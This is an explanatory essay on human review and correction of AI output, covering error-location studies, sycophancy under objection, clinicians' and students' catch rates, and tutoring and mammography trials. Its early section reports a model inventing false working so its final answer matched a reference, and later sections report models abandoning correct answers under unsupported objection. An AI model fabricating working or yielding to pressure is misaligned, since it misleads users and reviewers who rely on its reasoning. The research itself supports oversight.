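Finding a mistake and fixing it are separate skills, as *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed with models that are now very old. The best of them, GPT-4, correctly identified the first wrong step in a solution, or the absence of one, 52.87% of the time.

The researchers then supplied the location of the error themselves. Their software deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then had the model PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. Between 18% and 44% of wrong answers became right, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the software restarted from a random step. Supplying the location therefore raised the success rate by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the model received no explanation of the error. This suggests that a reviewer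 who can only identify the wrong step is still giving useful help.

The method also made up to 11% of correct answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on one task, it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. This is an argument for correcting only the answers that fail a check.

Models struggled to find mistakes even when they had a reference solution. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), GPT-4o found the first wrong step in 54% of students' solutions to school-level problems and 39% of solutions to harder ones. When given a reference solution, it found 64% and 44%. Most models did better still if they first rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, probably because the steps were then easier to compare. A model's ability to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it could find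 the error in someone else's attempt. The models dated from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

Giving a model the answer can lead it to write false working. Srivatsa and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-72B-Math was given the reference solution and asked to correct a student's solution. It left the first mistake in place and invented later steps so that the final number matched. In a homework tutor, this would replace a wrong answer that a simulator can catch with a right answer and a false explanation. A reviewer who supplies the final current in a circuit should therefore also check the model's working.

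### Editing the text instead of commenting on it

A reviewer can also edit the model's written reasoning directly. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such edits with ordinary comments, using 20,000 hard science and mathematics questions. The reviewer was mostly software with access to the reference solutions. In the "expert" version, a professional could also do some of the calculations by hand.

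| Method | Right at first | After one correction | After up to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 54.2% | 65.2% | 80.4% |
| Edits | 54.2% | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| Edits, expert version | 54.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |

The model corrected 24% of the wrong answers after one comment and 45% after one edit. With each edit, the software also cut most of the text that followed it, hid numbers elsewhere, highlighted the change and had another model condense the result. Without this processing, the correction rate fell by 23%. In early trials, the model often read the edited solution and then wrote the same wrong ending again, so only letting reviewers edit the solution may achieve much less.

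Editing's advantage also shrinks against stronger alternatives. In a separate comparison that started from 81.6%, editing reached 96.8% by the fifth round and a step-by-step form of interaction reached 96.1%. A model that only criticised its own work reached 90.6%, a gain of 9 points compared with 15 for editing.

Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Co-FactChecker*, suggest why editing might work better than commenting. An edit removes the mistake, whereas a comment leaves it in the conversation, where it can keep influencing the model. They prove that editing can reach a lower error than any amount of commenting, but the proof assumes that a mistake left in the text always does some harm. Although plausible for many models, this assumption is most of what they needed to prove.

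Their experiment gives the idea modest support. A model labelled claims as true, false or something in between, and a simulated expert who could see the published fact-check gave it feedback. Editing scored 4 points higher than comments on F1, a measure of accuracy, on each of two datasets, but both margins of error included zero. On one dataset, the gap was 8 points with a small model and 2 points with a model five times the size. Zhou and colleagues instead found a larger gap for larger models, so neither study is a reliable guide to how editing would work with today's best models.

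Neither comments nor edits worked well in Zhou and colleagues' tests when the model had misread an image. The reviewer corrected the reasoning, but the model could still misread the same image. Correcting a separate written description that overrides the image, as was done at Georgia Tech, may work better.

To edit a model's reasoning, a reviewer must also be able to see it. OpenAI, for example, returns GPT-6 Astra's reasoning only in encrypted form, so a reviewer could edit the model's written solution but not its reasoning.

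### When the correction is wrong

A model that follows corrections faithfully will also follow bad ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that it may even invent a justification for the reviewer's mistake. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) describes a system that accepts comments while the model is still reasoning. The paper acknowledges that wrong comments can make the results worse and that the system has no explicit way to correct them.

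The simplest experiment is to object without giving a reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models had room for a full reply, they abandoned between 4% and 20% of their right answers and corrected between 34% and 50% of their wrong ones. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), Qwen3-4B corrected only 12% of its wrong answers on one test, compared with 43% when it had more room.

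The earlier rule for when a review helps implies that, ignoring the review's cost, an objection raises accuracy only if the share of initially correct answers is below a limit, which is 76% for Qwen3-4B on that test. Escalated answers are usually right much less often than that, so even an objection with no specific content would raise accuracy on average. A detailed comment's content should therefore get credit only if the comment raises accuracy more than "Are you sure?" does.

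Other small models did much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the models gave up 42% to 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% to 14% of their wrong ones, which puts the limit at about 24%. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. Reply length might explain some of the disagreement with Lee, but the wording and the questions also differed.

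Larger models vary widely in how they respond to the same objection. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave six commercial models an arithmetic task with a known answer. After each model answered, a scripted user stated the opposite with fair confidence. The researchers compared the result with an otherwise identical conversation without the objection.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often after the user's remark, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually checked its work instead. It showed fresh calculations in 15% of replies when the user did not object and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with fresh calculations ended on the right answer. A mistaken reviewer would do far more damage with Haiku than with Sonnet. Both models ran without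 extended reasoning, and using it might have made them steadier.

Sonnet was less likely to change an answer that came with written working, whether or not the working was correct. Huang and Zhang gave it a full derivation as its earlier answer and then disputed the result. Sonnet abandoned a correct derivation in 4% to 6% of replies and corrected one with a planted error in 38% to 57%, depending on the wording. It corrected wrong answers without working more often. On a fresh set of problems, it was unclear whether a correct derivation made Sonnet less likely to abandon a right answer. Even so, a reviewer who disputes a fully worked solution would be wise to name the faulty step.

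Making a model less likely to change its answers can also keep it from correcting its mistakes. Lee altered the internal activations of Qwen3-4B so that it stopped abandoning right answers, and the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern that models that resist unsupported objections may also become less responsive to real evidence.

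A safer approach is to rerun the automated check after the correction, using a separate reading of the diagram. If the simulator instead uses the reviewer's corrected description, a mistake in the correction becomes another error shared by the solution and the check.

### Simulated reviewers and real ones

In many of these experiments, software acted as the reviewer and usually had access to the correct answer. This lets researchers test thousands of problems and give different models the same kind of help. It can't show whether a person would have found the mistake, how long that would have taken, or whether their comment would have been clear. *Feedback by Design* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that loosely structured user comments are sparse and noisy, and mostly amount to accepting or rejecting a reply. For untrained users, the "something is wrong" row in the table above may be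 more realistic than the row below it.

Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated reviewer with university students on 200 problems that the model had failed. After up to four rounds, the students had repaired 172 of the solutions and the simulation 150. The simulation's total rose by exactly 50 in each round after the first, which suggests that the researchers chose the problems according to when the simulation solved them. If so, the comparison doesn't show how the two would do on an ordinary set of failures.

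Simulations can also hide that a comment had no effect. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception. The models changed their answers about as often whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception, because they dropped the role and solved the problem afresh. Those models could often solve the problems already, unlike a model whose answer has failed several retries. Even so, the result suggests that any study of reviewers would benefit from a control in which some wrong answers get a comment about a different mistake. If the model repairs those just as often, the content of the comments isn't helping.

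Sahnan and colleagues tested their system with only five people, two of whom worked for fact-checking organisations. Overall, participants preferred editing to dialogue and rated the usefulness of working with the AI at 3.3 out of 5. One needed a couple of rounds to realise that the system was changing the existing text instead of writing a new reply. Another found that the system had misinterpreted a comment and edited the wrong thing, and that the reasoning was then hard to correct. Showing the reviewer each edit before the model continues would probably prevent this, but would add some time to each case.

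## Experiments on reviewers: whether people notice the errors

The simulated reviewers in the experiments above usually had access to the correct answer. A real reviewer has to find the mistake before correcting it, often after reading a fluent AI-generated solution. Researchers can measure how well people find mistakes by giving them AI output with known errors and counting how many they catch.

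### Doctors editing AI-written messages

The experiment closest to correcting a draft is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

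PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they reviewed. Only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

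Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An organisation that counts every edited draft as checked would overestimate how much checking takes place.

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. No failed check warned the doctors about particular drafts, so their task was closer to spot-checking answers that had passed than to correcting escalated ones. Reviewers who know that an answer has failed would therefore probably have a catch rate higher than one in three.

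Review has worked better in other studies. *For the record*, an overview of speech software for medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since nothing on the page looks wrong. Two of the four errors in Biro's study were omissions. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of a model's responses, and the supervising doctors caught most of them. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked, because it is based on their own reports.

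### When the AI's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

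The doctors with the original suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

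However, the comparison group had good advice, so some of the gap may be due to the other group's lack of it. A third group working without AI would show how far the wrong advice lowered doctors' performance below their unaided level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided baseline.

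In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. They recorded each doctor's own answer first, so they could see who changed their mind. The doctors then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer before the next question. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

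In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%). Their judgement of the sources made a large difference.

| Starting point | What the doctor did | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
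| Doctor right, AI wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, an escalated circuit problem often comes with similar material, such as a neat description and a page of correct algebra, which a reviewer could easily take as support for a wrong answer.

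### Students checking circuits and code

In *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025), students in a power systems course at Georgia Tech checked an AI solution to a circuit problem. In spring 2025, 30 students received a solution by ChatGPT o1 that contained three errors and were told to identify, explain and correct all of them.

The task was to choose components that limit the reactive power at the source (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) as the load varies. The model's design let it reach 48 units, although the best design keeps it to 24. Most of the arithmetic was right. A simulator would have confirmed the currents in the model's circuit without revealing that a better circuit existed, so an automated check may miss this kind of mistake and leave people to find it.

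The students knew that the solution was wrong. Eleven found all three errors, five found two, seven found one, and seven, almost a quarter of the students, found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%.

An earlier class had an easier time reviewing a weaker model's work. In 2023, GPT-4 made nearly a dozen errors on a similar problem, many of them obvious, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. Yet 18 of the 28 failed to produce a fully correct solution. The comparison is rough because the classes and problems differed, but it suggests that a better model's errors can be harder for reviewers to find.

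Students did better with programs that had failed a specific test. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. GPT-4o-mini wrote code from each student's instructions, and the software ran it against hidden tests. If the code passed, the software usually planted a small bug in it. The student saw which test had failed and could edit the code or give the model new instructions.

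| First bug in the task | Solved by the student's next response | Solved when the student edited the code | Average runs when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in correct code | 89.9% | 92.2% | 1.5 |
| The model's own | 51.2% | 63.3% | 2.2 |

Fixing a planted bug typically meant changing four characters, compared with 24 for one of the model's own bugs, which often came from vague instructions. Repair rates for planted errors therefore probably overstate the rates for real ones, as in the experiments on models. People are also more likely to notice larger errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that shifted a rating by two points and 55% of those that shifted it by four.

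People can also trust an AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 quiz conversations with ChatGPT. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly, which happened more often than following an incorrect suggestion. A reviewer with the same habit might reject a correct solution when an automated check wrongly flags it.

### How much experience helps

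A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest breakdown of results by reviewers' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
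|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread over half of these mammograms. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a test that used only correct suggestions would not have shown this difference.

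Beginners may also gain the most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

If the check works well, most escalated answers are wrong, so a junior reviewer will mostly have to resist bad advice. A circuit course would do better to send mismatches to the instructor or its strongest assistants than to whoever is free. It could also test reviewers on wrong solutions beforehand, because someone who solves circuits well alone may still accept a convincing wrong answer.

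### Whether people and AI do better together

These experiments belong to a much larger literature on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference, measured as Hedges' *g*, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), where *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Pairs did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

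Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

The 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 results allow the second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some mistakes may remain. The benchmark is also slightly too demanding, because it uses whichever score turned out to be higher in the experiment, which favours scores that were high by luck.

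The dermatology experiment follows the same pattern. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by copying all of the AI's answers.

These averages cover whole sets of tasks, including the many on which the AI is right, so they don't show that a circuit solver should drop its reviewers. Its reviewers see mainly the cases where the AI has failed. In the invented batch from the first section, the model was right on 80 of 100 circuits but on only four of the 19 that the check flagged. A competent person should easily beat the model on those 19, and human-AI pairs have tended to do well when the person is better than the AI.

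The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, as they do when software escalates only some cases. However, this is a correlation across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as an idea to test further.

### Anchoring, rare errors and the effect of a flag

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first can anchor on it, which means they start from that answer and don't move far enough away. The mammography results fit this explanation, although correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the comparison column. Anchoring can't explain everything, because the dermatologists formed their own answers first and still gave up a third of their correct ones when the AI disagreed.

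Reviewers also save effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced automation bias to how people divide their attention. People skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that they defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. A busy assistant facing three equations with complex numbers has both reasons to accept the model's answer.

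A related explanation is that people stop looking for errors when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested that their doctors had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025) makes the same argument about accurate medical AI. The speech-software figures also fit this explanation, since review removed most errors from error-filled notes, while only four of the 18 drafts Biro's doctors saw contained errors. But medical notes and patient messages differ in many other ways. A proper test would hide the same errors among different numbers of sound drafts, and none of these studies did that.

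Errors in real use can be much rarer than four in 18. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tutors found factual errors in five of 3,617 AI-drafted messages, or about one in 720. Fatigue could make such errors even harder to catch, but sessions of six or 18 cases are too short to measure its effect late in a long shift.

Flagging answers that fail a check should help most with the rarity of errors. In the invented batch, one in five answers was wrong overall, but four in five of the flagged answers were. A reviewer who knows this has good reason to keep looking. The advantage shrinks as the model improves, though. Suppose a model gets 99% of answers right, and the check catches 90% of its errors but also flags 5% of its right answers. Of 1,000 answers, the check would flag nine wrong ones and about 50 right ones. Only 15% of flagged answers would be wrong, and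 the reviewer might start to ignore the flag.

The flag probably does less to reduce anchoring. It gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the answer, but the reviewer still reads the model's description of the circuit, which may influence how they interpret the diagram. The Georgia Tech students had the equivalent of a flag, and seven of 30 found nothing. The programming students could see which test had failed and rerun the code after each change, which is much more useful than a general warning. For a circuit, the equivalent would be to let the reviewer rerun the simulator after each change.

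A label can also change people's choices even when it carries no information about quality. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 125 students and professionals choose between two repairs to insecure code, then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this, but there were signs that some tended to switch to the repair labeled as human-written. A "failed" label might similarly lead some reviewers to change right answers. To measure its effect, researchers could show the same right and wrong solutions with and without the label, then count both the errors caught and the right answers made wrong.

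Flags may also affect how reviewers treat unflagged answers. In the invented batch, only five of the 81 answers that passed were wrong, and a reviewer who spot-checks them knows that they passed. Errors would be rarest and misplaced trust greatest among these answers, so the results for unwarned doctors better indicate what spot checks will catch.

### Remedies and what they cost

Any remedy adds to review time, which is already substantial. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how errors and unnecessary details in drafts can give doctors more editing to do.

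**Solving before seeing the answer.** A reviewer who has already solved the problem can compare the model's answer with their own. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), students who had solved at least part of a problem checked the AI's signs, units and logic. But all 20 AI solutions were correct, so the study doesn't show whether these students would have caught a mistake.

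There is little evidence that it matters whether the person or the AI answers first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses both as a first opinion and as a second one. The dermatology study always put the doctor first, so it can't show whether that order helped. One of the Georgia Tech students solved the circuit problem first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and was then unsure how to proceed.

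Chen and colleagues estimate that solving an average circuit takes 10 minutes, so solving the five problems that needed comments would have added at least 50 minutes to their estimated 90. A reviewer could instead spend a few seconds noting the direction of each source before opening the model's description. That would guard against the most common misreading, though nobody in these studies tried it.

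Supervisors can plant known errors in the review queue to keep reviewers alert and to measure how many they catch. The Auckland students described a more careful attitude to checking AI code after working with planted bugs, but Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test whether the students later caught more real errors.

Planting one error for every 20 real cases would add about 5% to review time, plus the time to prepare the errors and make sure that none goes out. Measuring a reviewer this way is slow because even 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate. Someone who catches 15 of them has a measured rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Instead of inventing errors, a circuit course could plant the model's own past misreadings, such as the wiring error in P 8.4-1.

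**Highlighting the doubtful step.** The closest experiments to this test explanations, which usually support the AI's answer instead of showing where it might be wrong. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Across the experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can help people accept right answers without helping them reject wrong ones.

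A highlight from a failed check might do better, since it directs attention to a disagreement. Being told where the error was helped models in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues, and failed tests probably helped the Auckland students, but neither study compared reviewers with and without a highlight. A highlight takes little time to read, but a reviewer might check only that step. A simulator that exposes a wrong current also doesn't show whether a misreading or an algebra mistake caused it.

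**Adding a second reviewer.** The published counts give a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer could help. Of Biro's 20 doctors, 25% caught the ketoacidosis. If two of them had checked the draft separately, there would have been a 45% chance that at least one caught it. In the Georgia Tech class, 37% of students found all three errors, and at least 61% of possible pairs include a student who did. These pair figures assume that the pair acts on every error either person finds.

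An AI model can also serve as the second opinion. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. In the study, groups that combined people and models were more accurate than either alone because people and models made different errors.

The second reviewer should start from the original diagram, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or corrected description. The tendency Iannone and colleagues observed suggests some people would favour a version because a person had written it. Two separate reviews would double the time for the original 83 circuit problems from 90 minutes to about three hours.

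## Field trials and working deployments: what review costs and adds

In the experiments above, researchers planted the errors, and the reviewers had little else to do. At work, errors occur at their natural rate, other people are waiting, and somebody pays for the reviewer's time. None of the deployments below sends only failed answers to a person, so each offers only partial evidence of how well human correction of failed answers would work in practice.

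### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a randomised trial by Google and Eedi, an online maths platform, in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. Whenever a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint about the mistake (91 students) or a chat with a tutor (74 students). For each chat session, the platform randomly assigned the tutor to work alone or to supervise LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. In supervised sessions, the tutor read each message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it.

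LearnLM had an easier task than the circuit solver. The platform gave it the question, the student's wrong choice, the misconception behind that choice and an explanation of the right answer, so it never had to solve a problem unaided.

The table shows how students did after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
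| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than the hints at helping students correct their mistakes. The two were about equal on the first two measures, but LearnLM with a tutor did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic. The 95% interval for that difference is −1.4 to +12.4, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

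The last row may also be biased because it counts only students who started the next topic on the same day. That leaves 328 cases after LearnLM and 376 after a tutor alone, down from 467 and 504 in the other rows. If supervised sessions took longer, slower students may have been less likely to reach the next topic that day. Adjusting for earlier performance would remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all.

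No students received LearnLM's messages without a tutor's approval, so we can't tell from the trial what the supervision added. The tutors' edits may have produced the whole gain, or LearnLM may have done just as well alone. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis also lack a condition in which the AI works alone.

The researchers had an obvious reason not to let an untested model write to children unsupervised. But for each draft a tutor edited, they could have asked other teachers to compare the model's draft with the version the tutor sent, without telling them which was which. That would at least have shown how often the edits improved the drafts.

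### What the tutors' edits reveal

The trial's other results come from the platform's logs, which record what tutors did with each draft. These results have no comparison group, and the logs don't show whether a tutor checked a draft carefully or only glanced at it before clicking "approve".

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The researchers sorted the other 926 by the main reason for the edit.

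| Main reason | Share of edits | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing of the conversation | 44.3% | 410 |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | 311 |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 181 |

Most of the pacing edits let a student move on. LearnLM often responded to a right answer by asking the student to explain it, which annoyed students who already understood the point. An automated check would be unlikely to flag such a message, since nothing in it is false. A system that sent tutors only the drafts that failed a check would therefore have delivered most of these messages unedited, along with those whose tone the tutors changed. Drafts edited for pacing or tone make up about 16% of all drafts.

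The paper's main text lists pacing and tone as the two primary reasons for edits. Factual or contextual clarity was a more common reason than tone, but its share appears only in an appendix. Not all of the clarity edits corrected errors. In the published example, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. Still, there were about 311 clarity edits, far more than the five factual errors the study reports.

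After the trial, the researchers asked tutors to check the edited and rewritten drafts for false or harmful content. The tutors found those five errors in 926 drafts, and the researchers divided by all 3,617 drafts to get a rate of 0.1%. The paper describes no similar audit of the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, so the count would not include any errors that tutors overlooked in those drafts during the trial. The rate of one in 720 given earlier is therefore a minimum. The rate among the audited drafts was one in 185.

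The true error rate may still be low. If tutors had caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors editing patient messages did, there would have been 15 in total, or 0.4% of drafts. Independent teachers could check this by reading a random sample of the approved drafts. If they found no errors in 300, the rate among approved drafts would probably be below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.4% would take about 750 drafts with no errors.

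Three of the five errors were misstatements of the question or the student's answer. In one, LearnLM wrote that the student's choice, option D, was "Certain", and the tutor changed this to "Impossible". These are misreadings of a kind, although LearnLM had received the question as text.

Another draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3 by changing one character. The paper's headline figure is that 76.4% of drafts needed minimal or no edits. The paper counts all edits of one or two characters as minimal because nearly all of them removed or changed an emoji, so it counts this correction as minimal too. An organisation that judged the importance of review by the size of edits would also wrongly treat such corrections as minor.

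### Slower sessions, more students per hour

Tutors in the trial switched between the two kinds of session within the same hour, so the researchers couldn't measure how much time tutors spent on each. Instead, they ran a simulation afterwards in which six tutors did their usual job and six others played students. The "students" started a new session every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left someone waiting for more than a minute.

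| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Sessions at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Tutor's time per session | 1.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Cost per session | £1.00 | £0.86 |

The fourth row follows from the third, since an hour divided by 41.2 sessions is about 1.5 minutes. Supervising LearnLM saved a tutor roughly 14 seconds per session, which raised the tutor's output per hour by 16%. Each session lasted 31% longer for the student, so session length alone doesn't reflect the tutor's gain in productivity.

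The paper is inconsistent about whether the session lengths come from the simulation or the trial. If they come from the trial, students with LearnLM also spent longer being tutored, which could explain part of their advantage on the next topic.

The simulation measured how many sessions tutors could handle before they were overwhelmed, but not whether they still noticed mistakes at that point. A typical supervised session had about eight turns, so a tutor working at full capacity had well under half a minute for each draft. Repeating the simulation with a few wrong drafts at each workload would show how many sessions a tutor can supervise safely, which may be fewer than 3.5 at once.

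The saving was small partly because the messages were short. Let *r* be the time to read and judge a draft, *f* the share of drafts that need changes, *e* the time to make the changes and *w* the time to write the text from scratch. Reviewing every draft saves time if

*r* + *fe* < *w*

The tutors changed 25.6% of drafts. Assuming each change took as long as writing a new message, reviewing would save time only if reading and judging a draft took less than 74% of the time needed to write a message. A tutor can type "What is 2x − 10x?" in a few seconds, and may need nearly as long to decide whether it is the right question for that student. A full page of working takes much longer to write, so reviewing a draft of it could save more time.

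Review can take longer than the task itself when the reviewer has to do the task to judge the answer. The circuit researchers estimate that a reviewer takes 13 minutes to solve an average problem and then comment on the model's solution, compared with 10 minutes to write the solution by hand. The loop can still save time overall because most problems never reach a reviewer. But for the hardest cases, it may be quicker to skip the model and have the reviewer write the answer.

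### One radiologist or two

The strongest field evidence on using AI to direct experts' attention comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with screening in which software helped decide how many radiologists should read each one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups in equal numbers, according to HealthDay (2026).

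The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

An interim analysis found that this cut the number of readings by 44%, which fits the design. If every woman has one reading and a share *d* has a second, readings per woman fall from 2 to 1 + *d*, so a 44% cut means that *d* is about 12%. The saving in radiologists' time could be smaller, because they may spend longer on each reading when there are scores and marks to consider.

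The main risk of using fewer readers is missing more cancers, so Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all diagnosed cancers that the screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
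| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI was no worse. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a larger gain in sensitivity, from 60% to 71.1%, for women with extremely dense breasts.

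The rise in sensitivity probably overstates how many harmful cancers standard screening would have missed. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Earlier detection may have helped some of those women, while others may have had tumours that grew too slowly to do any harm. Using the standard group's total of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 as the denominator for both groups, the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI-supported screening give a sensitivity of about 77% instead of 80.5%.

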